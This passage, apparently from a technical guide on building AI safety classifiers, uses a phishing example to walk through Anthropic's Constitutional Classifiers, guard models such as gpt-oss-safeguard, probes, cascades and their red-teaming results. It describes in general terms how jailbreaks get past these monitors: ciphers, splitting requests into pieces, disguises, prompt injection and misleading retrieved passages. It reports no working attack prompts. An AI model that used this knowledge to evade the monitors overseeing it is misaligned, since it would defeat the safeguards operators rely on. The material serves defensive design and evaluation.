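The user keeps the greeting and the false claim, since the code can't take back text that is already on the screen. A later drop in the score wouldn't help a harmless answer either, because the code would already have stopped it. What matters is the highest score at any point, so Sharma and colleagues gradually changed the training to reflect this. They replaced p_t with

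(1 − ω) × (current score) + ω × (highest score so far)

and raised ω from 0 to 1 over the first three-quarters of training. Using the highest score from the start could make training unstable, because only one token in each answer would then provide a correction.

A long harmless answer has many chances to cross the threshold. If each token had an independent one-in-100,000 chance of a false alarm, the code would wrongly stop about 0.6% of 600-token answers. Neighbouring scores aren't independent, so the true rate would probably be lower. But an operator should still test the threshold on the highest score in each complete answer.

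The classifier can also react too late. Sharma and colleagues ran 10,000 jailbreak attempts, and the system blocked 96.7% of them. They then took each answer that the output classifier had blocked and cut it off where the classifier's score first crossed the threshold. In 117 cases, or 1.17% of all attempts, another model judged that the text before the cut already contained harmful information.

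### Choosing a threshold on harmless traffic

To choose a threshold, the operator first decides what share of harmless exchanges it is prepared to block. It then scores a large sample of harmless exchanges and finds the lowest threshold that stays within this limit. Finally, it measures how many harmful exchanges the classifier catches at that threshold. With 10,000 harmless exchanges and 500 phishing attempts, the invented results might be:

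| Threshold | Harmless exchanges flagged | Phishing attempts caught |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 240 (2.4%) | 485 (97%) |
| 0.70 | 90 (0.9%) | 460 (92%) |
| 0.80 | 48 (0.48%) | 430 (86%) |
| 0.95 | 6 (0.06%) | 310 (62%) |

With a limit of 0.5% on wrongful blocks, the operator would choose a threshold of 0.80 and miss 14% of the phishing attempts. If that is too many, the operator can accept more wrongful blocks or train a better classifier.

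Very low limits need a much larger sample, because six flags in 10,000 could easily come from a classifier whose true rate is half or double that. Ordinary traffic also contains a few real violations, and if the operator counts them as harmless, they push the threshold up. Five phishing attempts miscounted this way would use up a limit of five flags, but only a tenth of a limit of 50.

A system with two classifiers needs two thresholds, and a harmless exchange counts as a false positive if either classifier flags it. Sharma and colleagues tried many pairs of thresholds and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks within three limits on false positives. The false-positive rate could rise by at most 0.5 percentage points on longer conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations, and by at most 5 points on OR-Bench, whose harmless prompts look dangerous. On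 single questions from WildChat, the total rate could be at most 5%.

### How Anthropic built its first Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic built the version that it considered practical to deploy in five steps:

1. Staff wrote a constitution for chemical weapons. Its harmful list covers acquiring, producing and weaponising the most tightly controlled chemicals. Its harmless list includes school chemistry, cooking and cleaning products.
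2. A helpful-only model, which has no training to refuse, wrote prompts for every category and then harmful and harmless answers to them. Another model filtered out any refusals that slipped in.
3. Software reworded the examples, translated them, varied the system prompts and applied known jailbreak techniques, often several at once. Each example kept its original label.
4. Anthropic trained an input and an output classifier on the results, starting from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model. It added harmless queries from contractors to reduce false positives.
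5. It chose the pair of thresholds as described above.

The third step targets jailbreaks. A classifier trained on the same forbidden request in French, in verse and inside a story is less likely to associate harm with one style.

The harmless list also includes serious crimes unrelated to chemistry, such as "creating a phishing scam", so this classifier should let the phishing email through. Anthropic wanted it to learn the boundary of one subject, and other safeguards have to cover the rest. An operator who relied on it to block harmful content in general would have no protection against phishing.

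For a phishing classifier, the operator could use V1 to V4 as the harmful list and start the harmless list with P1 to P4. The harmless list would need many more entries, such as genuine bank notices, crime novels and questions about online safety. When Sharma and colleagues added examples from their harmless list, robustness improved by over 40%. Harmless examples help to catch attacks because, without them, a classifier gives fairly high scores to innocent chemistry questions. The operator then has to raise the threshold to stay within the false positive limit, and more attacks score below it.

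Because the input and output classifiers were separate, Anthropic needed a very broad rule to stop coded answers from getting past the output classifier. It trained the input classifier to flag any attempt to teach the model a cipher or a new language, whatever the message says. This also blocks a child who wants to write to the model in a home-made secret alphabet.

### The results from 2025

Anthropic tested two versions, and their results are easy to confuse. It attacked an early prototype with human red-teamers, then ran automated tests on the more practical version:

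| | Prototype | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Chemical weapons |
| Attacks | Over 3,000 hours by people | 10,000 synthetic jailbreaks |
| Result | No universal jailbreak | Success rate of 4.4%, compared with 86% without classifiers |
| Effect on ordinary traffic | Refused about 44% | Refused 0.38 percentage points more |
| Extra compute | More than the later version | 23.7% |

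The red-teamers tried to get answers to ten forbidden questions and could earn up to $15,000 for a technique that worked on all of them. None of the 183 active participants got fully detailed answers to more than six, even across all of their own attempts. But the system they tested refused 44% of traffic, which is too restrictive to sell, so the 3,000 hours of red-teaming don't establish that a usable version would have resisted equally well.

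A programming error briefly made it seem that one participant had found a universal jailbreak. The classifier had flagged the answers correctly, but the error let up to 128 more tokens reach the user. The code that acts on a classifier's score therefore needs testing as much as the classifier does.

The 86% figure is high partly because Anthropic discarded attack prompts that failed even on a model without safety training. On a sample of the human red-teamers' prompts, a Claude model without classifiers gave a harmful answer only about 14% of the time. An input classifier reduced this to 2%, and adding an output classifier reduced it to 0.5%. A success rate depends on the attacks as well as the defence, so rates from different sets of attacks aren't comparable.

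The 0.38-point increase in refusals represents about 19 of 5,000 conversations, and Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) notes that it wasn't statistically significant. The classifiers affected chemistry questions more. They blocked a further 3.4% of chemistry conversations from WildChat that Claude would have answered. They also flagged 26% of the chemistry questions in GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions, compared with 1.5% in an easier exam. A phishing classifier would probably have its highest error rate among bank staff and security trainers, and an average over all users would hide this.

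In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to attack a system that guarded against questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants who got past at least one of the eight questions spent about 3,700 hours between them. Nobody got past all eight in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two days. One of them used a universal jailbreak, and another used one that Anthropic considered borderline universal.

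A motivated group found a universal jailbreak within a week, although the conditions helped the attackers in some ways. They could see immediately from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real criminal would have to try out the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal use it could have retrained them after the first successes.

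*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Persic and colleagues, 2026) presents a successor that reads the prompt and answer together. According to Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers*, it is more robust than its predecessor, refuses far fewer harmless requests and needs only about 1% extra compute.

### Fixed lists and policies read at run time

An operator who doesn't want to train a classifier can use a ready-made guard model. Some, such as Meta's Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma, come with a fixed list of harms. They are quick to install, but their supplier has already decided what counts as fraud. P2 permits training emails in which a note replaces the request for a password, and an operator who wanted one of these models to permit them too would have to retrain it.

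OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, by contrast, takes the operator's own policy and the content to be judged as input, and returns a verdict with its reasoning. Given the phishing policy and the novelist's exchange, it should return "1, V1", with the reasoning that the answer contains a complete email in which a bank asks for a password. If the operator changes P2, the new wording applies to the next exchange.

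OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard in two sizes with public weights in October 2025. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b*, the larger model has 117 billion parameters, uses 5.1 billion of them for each token, and fits on a single data-centre GPU. The 20b version has 21 billion parameters and is faster. The operator can choose how long the model reasons before it answers.

OpenAI developed the method for an internal tool, Safety Reasoner. The company trained a model by rewarding it for reaching the same verdicts as human experts. The tool lets OpenAI launch a product with a strict policy and relax the policy later without retraining the model. This flexibility requires a lot of compute, and in some launches safety reasoning used up to 16% of the total.

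### What an F1 score measures

Researchers usually compare guard models by F1, which combines two other measures. Precision is the share of flagged items that really break the policy. Recall is the share of violations that the classifier flags, which earlier formulas called the detection rate. F1 is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is high only when precision and recall are both high. In the earlier comparison, the narrow rule blocked 70 harmless exchanges and 80 of the 100 harmful ones. Its precision was 80/150, or 0.53, its recall was 0.80, and its F1 was 0.64. The blanket rule had a recall of 0.99, but only 99 of the 2,000 exchanges it blocked were harmful, so its precision was 0.05 and its F1 was 0.09.

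If harmful and harmless exchanges had been equally common, the blanket rule's F1 would have been 0.99 with the same error rates. F1 therefore depends heavily on the proportion of violations in the test. That proportion is usually much higher in benchmarks than in real traffic, so a classifier with a high benchmark F1 may still be wrong about most of what it flags in use.

The following F1 scores are for two public benchmarks. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) gives the scores for its own models. Those for the fixed-list models come from Sai, Wen and Chen (2026), in *Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning*:

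| Model | Policy | OpenAI's moderation set | ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | Fixed list | 79.7% | 53.1% |
| ShieldGemma (9B) | Fixed list | 78.6% | 67.9% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | Read at run time | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | Read at run time | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| Safety Reasoner | Read at run time | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | Read at run time | 79.8% | 81.0% |

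ToxicChat consists of real questions to an open-source chatbot. The models that read a policy do much better on it, but the comparison favours them. OpenAI wrote a short policy for the ToxicChat test and used its own internal policies for its own moderation set, while the fixed-list models had to use their suppliers' categories and were scored against other people's labels. Being able to change the policy to suit the task is a real advantage, but these results don't prove that the models that read a policy judge a given rule better. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard is no better than the smaller one on either test, so an operator with a similar task could reasonably start with the smaller, cheaper model.

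The scores were lower when OpenAI gave the models several policies at once and required the right label under every one. The larger model got every label right for 46.3% of texts, the smaller for 43.6% and Safety Reasoner for 52.2%. As with the exact-set scores in SafePyramid, a model can fail this test and still correctly block a harmful text.

OpenAI warns that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can outperform its gpt-oss-safeguard model, especially on complex risks. It also says gpt-oss-safeguard needs too much time and compute to check everything on a large platform.

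Guard models that read instructions are also vulnerable to prompt injection. OpenAI tested whether a user could get its two gpt-oss-safeguard models to output a phrase that the system message said to withhold. The larger model withheld the phrase 73% of the time and the smaller one 51%, somewhat less often than the general models they were built from. OpenAI tested the models as chatbots, which isn't their intended use, so the rates may differ when they classify content.

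### When the verdict doesn't follow from the policy

A guard model can receive a policy and still classify text by what it learned in training. *LPG* (Li, Zhao and Xiao, 2026) tested for this by deleting only the rule that a text broke. The text then broke no rule in the policy, so a model that was applying the policy should have changed its verdict to "safe". Qwen3-4B, a small general model, did so in 64% of cases, and in 82% when it wrote out its reasoning first. DynaGuard-8B, which its developers trained specifically to read policies, did so in only 36%.

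An operator that relaxes a rule could easily run into this problem. It might delete V2 because too many firms complained about blocked notices of new bank details, and then find that the guard model still blocks them. An operator can run the same test on any policy with little effort by removing one clause, rerunning the examples that broke it and checking whether the verdicts change.

The order of the rules can affect a classifier's accuracy. When Li and colleagues shuffled them, DynaGuard's accuracy fell from 81.7% to an average of 74.2%. Qwen3-4B's accuracy stayed at about 77% despite the shuffling when it reasoned in writing.

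Written reasoning helps in these tests, but the verdict may contradict it. In *ConsisGuard*, Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) found guard models that identified a harmful request in their reasoning and then labelled it safe, and others that explained why a request was permissible and then flagged it. To reduce such errors, they had a larger model write reasons for the correct verdicts, discarded examples in which the reasons misapplied the policy or didn't support the verdict, and trained a guard model on the rest. In a second stage, they identified the parts of the network that most affected the reasoning and the verdict, and trained the model to keep the two connected as they were in the consistent examples.

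The resulting model contradicted itself less often, but its average F1 was only slightly higher than that of GuardReasoner, an earlier model that also writes out its reasoning. The new model scored 81.6% on prompts and 81.7% on answers, compared with 80.8% and 81.2% for GuardReasoner. These gains are small compared with the differences between published figures for the same model. For Llama Guard 3 on one set of prompts, Wang and colleagues report an F1 of 71.4%, while Sai and colleagues report 99.5%.

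A model's reasoning can be consistent with its verdict even when both are wrong. The model can misread the phishing email, explain its misreading clearly and return the verdict that follows from it. Another training method that Wang and colleagues tried produced slightly more consistent reasoning but a lower F1. OpenAI warns that gpt-oss-safeguard's reasoning may even cite rules that aren't in the policy. Consistent reasons still help staff who handle complaints find which step went wrong.

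### Retrieved documents can change the verdict

Many products use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which searches a collection of documents and adds the relevant passages to the user's question before the model answers. If the guard model also receives these passages, they can affect its judgement even when they are harmless.

*RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) measured how adding Wikipedia passages to a request affects the judgments of five guard models. Each model judged each of 6,795 harmful requests first by itself and then with five passages. Three of the models were versions of Llama Guard, and the other two were OpenAI's general-purpose gpt-oss models, instructed to act as guards.

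The passages changed the verdict on an average of 10.9% of requests, ranging from 3% to 24% depending on the model, and 72% of these changes were from right to wrong. When the models judged answers, 8.4% of verdicts changed, and 64% of a hand-checked sample had become wrong. A single passage was enough to cause most of the effect.

About two-thirds of the changed verdicts on harmless requests that look dangerous were corrections. Factual text seems to push the models towards "safe", so they flag fewer harmless requests by mistake but miss more harmful ones. If a bank's chatbot retrieves official security advice, its guard model could therefore be more likely to judge a phishing request safe.

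Longer reasoning reduced how often verdicts changed by only 0.5 to 1.5 percentage points in the one model tested. Instructions to ignore the documents made verdicts change less often in most cases, but for four of the five models, a larger share of the remaining changes to verdicts on requests were mistakes. A simpler precaution is to give the guard model the user's request without the documents. The operator would then need to check the documents separately, since an attacker could hide instructions in one of them.

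### Reasoning without the delay

A guard model that writes out its reasoning is slow because it generates hundreds of words before its verdict. In tests by Li and colleagues, Qwen3-4B took about 0.24 seconds to judge a text directly and 8.4 seconds when it reasoned first, a delay few users would accept for every message.

Two systems published in May 2026 keep some of the benefit by having the model reason without words. A language model normally chooses a word at each step and takes it as the next input. In latent reasoning, it instead takes its internal state as the next input for a small, fixed number of steps.

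LPG, by Li and colleagues, reasons in ten silent steps, four about the user's intention and six about the relevant rules. It then writes a verdict and the numbers of any broken rules. During training, a teacher model reasons in full sentences, and LPG learns to reach similar internal states without writing the sentences. CoLaGuard, by Sai and colleagues, first learns to write out its reasoning. Training then replaces the written steps one at a time until six silent ones remain.

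LPG took an average of 0.75 seconds, about 11 times faster than Qwen3-4B with written reasoning. Its accuracy on two benchmarks averaged 84.5%, compared with 71.1% for Qwen3-4B and 76.7% for DynaGuard-8B. Almost all of its lead over DynaGuard came from one benchmark, where it scored 96.9% against 81.7%. On the other, it scored 72.2% against 71.8%. LPG's training data came partly from the same collections as these tests. On a third benchmark, which LPG hadn't trained on, its F1 was 77.9%, compared with 87.8% for GPT-4o, a much larger general model from 2024.

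CoLaGuard ran 12.9 times faster than GuardReasoner and used 22.4 times fewer tokens. Their average F1 scores on prompts were almost the same, at 84.2% and 84.4%. These results are strong evidence that latent reasoning saves time, but weaker evidence that it improves judgement.

The operator also loses the written explanation. LPG still names the broken rule, which may be enough to tell a blocked user that the answer violated V1. CoLaGuard returns only safety labels and works with fixed categories, so it wouldn't help an operator whose policy changes every week.

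### Choosing between them

On the day after the phishing incident, the operator has a written policy but only one real example, which isn't enough to train a good classifier. At the hypothetical rate of 100 attempts a day used earlier, collecting 10,000 examples would take 100 days, even if staff found every one. A guard model that takes the policy as input can start immediately. Once the rule has stopped changing, the operator can train a faster classifier on the guard model's verdicts and synthetic examples. Staff should correct the verdicts first, because otherwise the new classifier would learn the guard model's mistakes.

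| Option | Labelled data | Speed | When the rule changes | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier trained on real examples | Thousands, or tens of thousands for the best results | Fast | Relabel and retrain | A stable rule and heavy traffic |
| Classifier trained from a constitution | Few real examples, mostly for testing | Fast enough to check every token | Edit the lists, generate new examples and retrain | A severe harm with few known cases |
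| Guard model with a fixed list | None, except for testing | Fast | Retrain, or wait for the supplier | Common harms that the list already covers |
| Guard model that reads the policy and reasons in writing | None, except for testing | Often several seconds | Edit the policy | New rules, unclear cases and complaints |
| Guard model that reads the policy and uses latent reasoning | None for a new rule, except for testing | Under a second in LPG's tests | Edit the policy | Rules that change often while users wait for answers |

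## Combining the checks in one running system

Each kind of check has different weaknesses. A rule check misses a reworded email, a classifier can misjudge texts that were rare in its training data, and a guard model may take several seconds to run. Running the most accurate check on every exchange would also be expensive. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) point out in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that monitoring all traffic with a model as capable as the chat model could double the cost. Operators therefore combine checks, so that one can catch what another misses and the expensive ones run only on suspicious exchanges.

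### When miss rates multiply

Suppose check A misses 10% of phishing attempts and wrongly flags 1% of harmless exchanges, while check B misses 20% and wrongly flags 0.5%. The operator can block an exchange when either check flags it, or only when both do. If the checks make their mistakes independently, the results are:

| | Phishing attempts missed | Harmless exchanges blocked |
|---|---|---|
| A alone | 10% | 1% |
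| B alone | 20% | 0.5% |
| Block if either flags | 2% | about 1.5% |
| Block only if both flag | 28% | 0.005% |

Miss rates multiply (0.10 × 0.20 = 0.02) only when either check can block an attempt by itself. When both must agree to block, an attempt gets through if either check misses it, so the miss rates nearly add up. The same problem affects a cascade, in which a check that uses little compute runs first and passes only suspicious cases to one that uses more. The second check never runs on attempts that the first lets through. The usual remedy is to make the first check very sensitive. If A missed only 1% of attempts, the pair would miss about 21%, slightly more than the 20% that B misses alone.

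*Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (2026) tested cascades on models that read images as well as text. When a second check had to confirm a probe's flags, wrongful flags fell to between 0% and 1.1%, but the pair caught fewer unsafe inputs than the probe alone. When the second check instead read everything the probe had passed, which was over 90% of the traffic, the pair still did worse than the stronger check alone.

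The 2% in the table also depends on independence. The general formula is

P(both miss) = P(A misses) × P(B misses, given that A has missed)

If B fails on every attempt that A misses, the second factor is 1 and the pair misses 10%, so B adds nothing. Checks often share mistakes. For example, a phishing email in an unusual language may be hard for both to catch.

Attackers make the problem worse by looking for texts that get past every check. In *False Floors* (2026), one model flagged 99–100% of attacks written to three templates, 45% of those written to a fourth and 6.7% of those written to a fifth. The average is about 70%, but the fifth template was also the most successful, so a sensible attacker would use it, and the model would miss 93% of those attacks. Multiplying average miss rates would badly underestimate that attacker's chances.

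*Agentic Security* (2026), which covers automated penetration testing, calculates an example in which 5% of cases are real and adding a second check raises the share of flags that are correct from 14% to 57%. The gain shrinks as the second check repeats more of the first one's mistakes, and vanishes if it repeats them all. Two prompts to the same model are therefore "one detector with extra latency". It recommends using a model from another provider, a different kind of evidence, or a rule check on something the first model can't fake.

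The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a similar approach for biology, in which OpenAI trains the chat model's refusals separately from its classifiers so that their errors are less correlated. Separate training doesn't guarantee this, so an operator should run both checks on the same labelled attacks and count how many both miss.

### Reading the prompt and answer together

Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers judged prompts and answers separately, and attackers could evade them by splitting harmful content into innocent-looking pieces or by disguising it. These techniques also made the model less capable. In tests by Cunningham and colleagues, Claude Opus 4's accuracy on GPQA's difficult science questions fell from 74% to 32% under one attack and to 49% under another. The difference between the two attacks worried them because it suggests that attackers could find a disguise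 that weakens the model even less.

Constitutional Classifiers++, which Anthropic published in January 2026, began by replacing the input classifier with an exchange classifier. This classifier first reads the prompt alone, then reads each new batch of the answer together with the prompt. Reading the two together exposes code words defined in the prompt, and a request split into pieces often becomes recognisable once the model starts combining the pieces. Cunningham and colleagues found that their ordinary input classifiers could classify exchanges without special training.

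They tested each system by offering rewards to people who could get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it worked on more than five questions, with at least half the detail that an unprotected model would give. Testers found 13 such attacks on the older design in 695,000 attempts, and two on the exchange classifier in 226,000. Four of the 13 worked on all eight questions and took an average of 27 hours to find. Only one attack on the exchange classifier worked on all eight, and it took 100 hours to find.

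The exchange classifier used about 50% more compute than the older pair, because a fairly large model now had to read every answer.

### A cheap check before an expensive one

The next version put a smaller exchange classifier in front of the main one. The small classifier screened every exchange and sent only those it flagged to the main classifier. Because a flag triggered a second check rather than a refusal, Cunningham and colleagues could set the small classifier's threshold low enough to catch the vast majority of known attacks.

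Let c₁ be the cost of running the small classifier on an exchange, c₂ the cost of running the large one, and e the share of exchanges that the small classifier passes on. The average cost per exchange is

c₁ + e × c₂

The small classifier used about a third as much compute as the large one and passed on about 10% of traffic. With c₂ set to 1, the total is 0.33 + 0.10 × 1, or about 0.43. The cascade therefore uses 43% as much compute as running the large classifier on everything, and the small classifier accounts for 0.33/0.43, or 77%, of that. Halving the share passed on would reduce the total to 0.38, while a first stage that used no compute would reduce it to 0.10.

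In practice the new system needed 5.4 times less compute than the single exchange classifier. A more efficient large classifier accounted for a factor of three, so the cascade contributed a factor of about 1.8. This is somewhat less than the 2.3 (1/0.43) that the formula predicts.

Testers found five high-risk vulnerabilities in 569,000 attempts, nearly the same rate as for the exchange classifier. No attack got answers to all eight questions in nearly as much detail as an unprotected model would give. However, experts outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for this system, using automated tools and considerable effort, so a bounty programme that finds none doesn't show that none exist.

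A cascade can also miss attacks that its lightweight first check doesn't flag. *Escalate or Close* (2026) measured this for attacks on websites, using a fast model called Jev as the main check. Jev alone escalated 98% of recent exploits for further review. When a lightweight set of rules ran first and passed Jev only the most unusual-looking 20% of traffic, the figure fell to 73%. For attacks that bypass a login, it was only 29%, because the rules treated most of them as completely normal traffic.

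First stages trained on known attacks missed some attacks of unfamiliar kinds. When the researchers left one family of attacks out of the training data, a cascade with a simple word-pattern model in front escalated 19% of that family, and one with a small language model escalated 79%. Jev alone escalated 99%. An operator should test a first-stage phishing classifier on kinds of phishing it wasn't trained on, such as fake courier notices if all its training examples imitated banks.

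The saving also depends on how much traffic goes to the larger model. *GLiNER Guard* (2026) pairs a classifier of 147 million parameters with a guard model of 8 billion. On a benchmark, passing 43% of prompts to the guard model gave an F1 of 77.4%, and passing 62% gave 81.1%. If compute is proportional to model size, the 62% setting saves only about a third of the compute needed to run the guard model on every prompt. Ordinary traffic contains far fewer violations than a benchmark, so an operator could expect to save more.

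### Probes inside the chat model

Since the small classifier accounted for most of the cascade's cost, Cunningham and colleagues replaced it with a probe, which combines the chat model's internal activations into a score. After token t, the probability that the exchange is harmful is

p_t = σ(W · ψ_t + b)

Here ψ_t is a long list of the model's activations at that token, W is a list with one learned weight per activation, and b is a constant. The probe multiplies each activation by its weight, adds up the results, and adds b to get the logit z_t. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) then converts the logit to a number between 0 and 1. A logit of 0 becomes 0.5, and a logit of 4 becomes 0.98.

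In the paper's example, a probe that reads 4,096 activations in each of 46 layers needs about 377,000 operations per token. A small separate model with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 21,000 times as many.

One word can produce a high logit by chance, so during training the probe averages the latest 16:

z̄_t = (z_t + z_{t−1} + … + z_{t−15}) / 16

If fifteen tokens score −2 and one scores 10, the average is −1.25, so the isolated spike has no effect. In use, the probe keeps a running average that gives recent tokens more weight, because this requires storing only one number.

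The training labels present a further difficulty, since they apply to whole exchanges. Two chapters of a crime novel could open with the same paragraphs, and only one might go on to include a usable phishing email. If training gave every token equal importance, it would push the score for the shared opening towards 0.5, although nothing in it is harmful. Cunningham and colleagues therefore give most weight to the tokens where the probe is most confident of harm:

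loss = Σ w_t × [loss at token t], where w_t = e^(z̄_t/τ) / Σ e^(z̄/τ)

The loss at each token is the same measure of confident error that Anthropic used for its first output classifier. The sum in the denominator runs over all the scored tokens, so the weights add up to 1. The constant τ controls how strongly the weights favour high scores, and Cunningham and colleagues set it to 1. With four invented scores for the phishing chapter, the calculation looks like this:

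| Latest part of the answer | z̄ | Weight | Loss if labelled harmful | Loss if labelled harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story about a fraudster | −3 | 0.001 | 3.05 | 0.05 |
| Greeting to the bank's customers | −1 | 0.006 | 1.31 | 0.31 |
| Claim that accounts are locked | 1 | 0.047 | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| Request for a password | 4 | 0.946 | 0.02 | 4.02 |
| **Simple average** | | | 1.17 | 1.42 |
| **Weighted total** | | | 0.04 | 3.86 |

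The chapter is harmful and the weighted loss is close to zero, so training doesn't push the probe to treat the story's opening as dangerous. If the same scores came from a harmless exchange, the weighted loss would be much higher than the simple average. This larger penalty for false alarms suits a system in which a single alarm can stop an answer.

Cunningham and colleagues tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming. About 1.4% of the attacks succeeded, nearly as few as with the classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5, which uses much more compute. Removing the averaging, removing the weighting, and reading fewer layers each made the probe worse. The probe also flagged harmless scientific questions more often than the separate classifiers did. The attackers had written their prompts for other systems, so the test didn't measure how well the probe resists people trying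 to defeat it.

Probes also have trouble with long texts. Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that probes trained on short prompts did poorly on long ones, where averaging across tokens can hide a short harmful passage. One of their remedies uses the highest-scoring tokens instead of the average. Google has since put probes into the public version of Gemini.

A probe works only with the model it was trained on, so the developer has to train a new one for each release. An operator that uses a model through an API usually can't read its activations and would need a small separate classifier instead.

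### Combining two scores

In Anthropic's final design, the probe scores every exchange while the model writes. If the score crosses a threshold, a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange too, and the system combines their logits:

z_final = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier

A phishing version might work as follows, with invented logits and a blocking threshold of 0:

| Exchange | Probe | Classifier | Final | Result |
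|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chapter with the complete email | 2.0 | 3.0 | 2.45 | Blocked |
| Bank customer's question about a suspicious message | 2.0 | −3.0 | −0.25 | Allowed |
| Chapter with a cleverly disguised email | 4.0 | −1.0 | 1.75 | Blocked |

If the system blocked an email only when both checks flagged it, the disguised email would get through, because the classifier rates it as harmless. A weighted score would catch it, because the probe's strong harmful score outweighs the classifier's score, which is only slightly on the harmless side.

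Combining two checks works best when they make different mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues compared how the checks ranked attempted jailbreaks, and found that the probe and the separate classifier agreed less closely than two separate classifiers did. The probe reads the chat model's activations, while the classifiers read the text. Combining the probe with a separate classifier also stopped more attacks than combining two separate classifiers. The researchers used the test data to choose how much weight to give each check, which tends to make results look better than they are, but equal weights did almost as well.

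### The four systems compared

| System | Compute for safeguards (oldest = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Per 1,000 attempts | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.01871 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.00885 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.00878 | 0.036% |
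| Probe, then weighted score | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.00505 | 0.050% |

Throughout December 2025, Anthropic ran the final system on Claude Sonnet 4.5's production traffic as a shadow deployment, meaning that it ran alongside the real service and recorded what it would have done. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the system flagged 0.05% for refusal. Out of a million queries, that is about 55,000 escalated and 500 flagged for refusal, so more than 99% of the escalated queries would have gone through.

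The most certain improvement is the reduction in compute. The probe uses almost none, so the formula gives a total of about 0.055, roughly an eighth of the two-stage cascade's 0.43. That matches the eightfold reduction Cunningham and colleagues report.

The evidence on robustness is weaker because testers found so few vulnerabilities. They spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found one, after 30 hours of work. It fell short of a universal jailbreak, which would have answered all eight questions with half the detail of an unprotected model. If the final system had been as vulnerable as the oldest one, testers would have found 3.7 vulnerabilities on average in 198,000 attempts. The chance of finding one or none would then be about 12%, assuming vulnerabilities turn up independently, so these results alone don't prove that the final system is more robust, though it probably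 is.

Changes to the test may have hidden some of the improvement. For the two most recent systems, Anthropic gave testers sample questions with the marking criteria and raised the top reward to $35,000, which should have made vulnerabilities easier to find. It also replaced four of the eight questions, so the campaigns aren't strictly comparable.

How much refusals fell depends on the starting point. Anthropic describes the final system's 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from its original classifiers, which had added 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate. But a later version of that original design refused 0.073%, and the drop from there is about a third. The exchange classifier and the two-stage cascade both refused slightly less than the final system.

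### Cascades in other products

Anthropic used the same design for the cybersecurity safeguards on Fable 5. The model's *System Card* (2026) describes a probe on all traffic and a separate language model that judges flagged exchanges together with the probe's verdict. In Anthropic's test on a hacking benchmark, the safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts, but only after an average of 27 turns. In long tasks, an attacker may therefore get some useful work out of the model before the safeguards block it.

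Fable 5's safeguards triggered in up to 5% of sessions, compared with 0.05% of queries in the earlier trial. This difference doesn't show that the cascade had become less accurate, because a session can contain many queries and Fable 5's rules deliberately covered much harmless work. Anthropic says Fable 5.1 had fewer false positives than Fable 5 did at launch, although it kept a wide safety margin.

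Anthropic warns that text the user never typed can trigger a block, because the checks on these models also read files, search results and material from connected services. Such material can also make a guard model err, as the tests with Wikipedia passages showed.

OpenAI's cascade for GPT-6 Astra first uses a fast classifier to check whether a conversation concerns biology and chemistry or cybersecurity. If it does, a reasoning model similar to gpt-oss-safeguard matches the answer to a list of threats and blocks it if the risk is high. OpenAI uses several topic classifiers, including some that read activations, and a flag from any of them is enough to escalate the conversation.

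Like a blanket rule, a topic filter is hard to bypass with a pretext, but it sends many more harmless exchanges to the compute-intensive model, including every student's biology question. Anthropic's probe tests for harm directly, which should save more compute, but harm is harder for a lightweight check to detect than topic.

Kramár and colleagues at Google tested a system with two thresholds. The probe allows a prompt that scores at or below the lower threshold, blocks one at or above the upper threshold, and sends the rest to a language model. When about 8% of prompts went to the language model, this cascade made fewer errors than either the probe or the language model alone, though the margins of error were wide. The researchers also report that a cascade could beat the language model at about a fiftieth of its cost, which would mean using it for only about 2% of prompts. The method didn't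 substantially reduce the success of attackers who adapted to it.

Blocking every answer with a high probe score saves a call to the language model, but it also blocks, without review, good answers that the probe mistakenly scores high. A phishing filter would probably make such mistakes, since a good answer to the bank customer may quote an entire phishing email. Having the second check review every high score is safer.

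### The phishing policy as a program

The following pseudocode applies the written phishing policy to a chat product. It uses the earlier rule check, a small exchange classifier and a guard model given the policy. In the code, "prompt" includes the earlier messages in the conversation.

```python
HOLD = 200         # characters to hold back while the answer streams
SUSPICIOUS = 0.30  # low, because a flag only leads to a second check

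def suspicion(prompt, answer):
    if rule_check(answer):
        return "rule"
    try:
        score = classifier(prompt, answer, timeout=0.2)   # seconds
    except Failure:
        return "classifier failed"        # never counts as harmless
    return "score" if score > SUSPICIOUS else None

def judge(prompt, answer):
    try:
        return guard_model(POLICY_PH, prompt, answer, timeout=20)
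    except Failure:                       # timeout, error or invalid label
        return "E", "guard failed"

def serve(user, prompt):
    answer, sent, reason = "", 0, None
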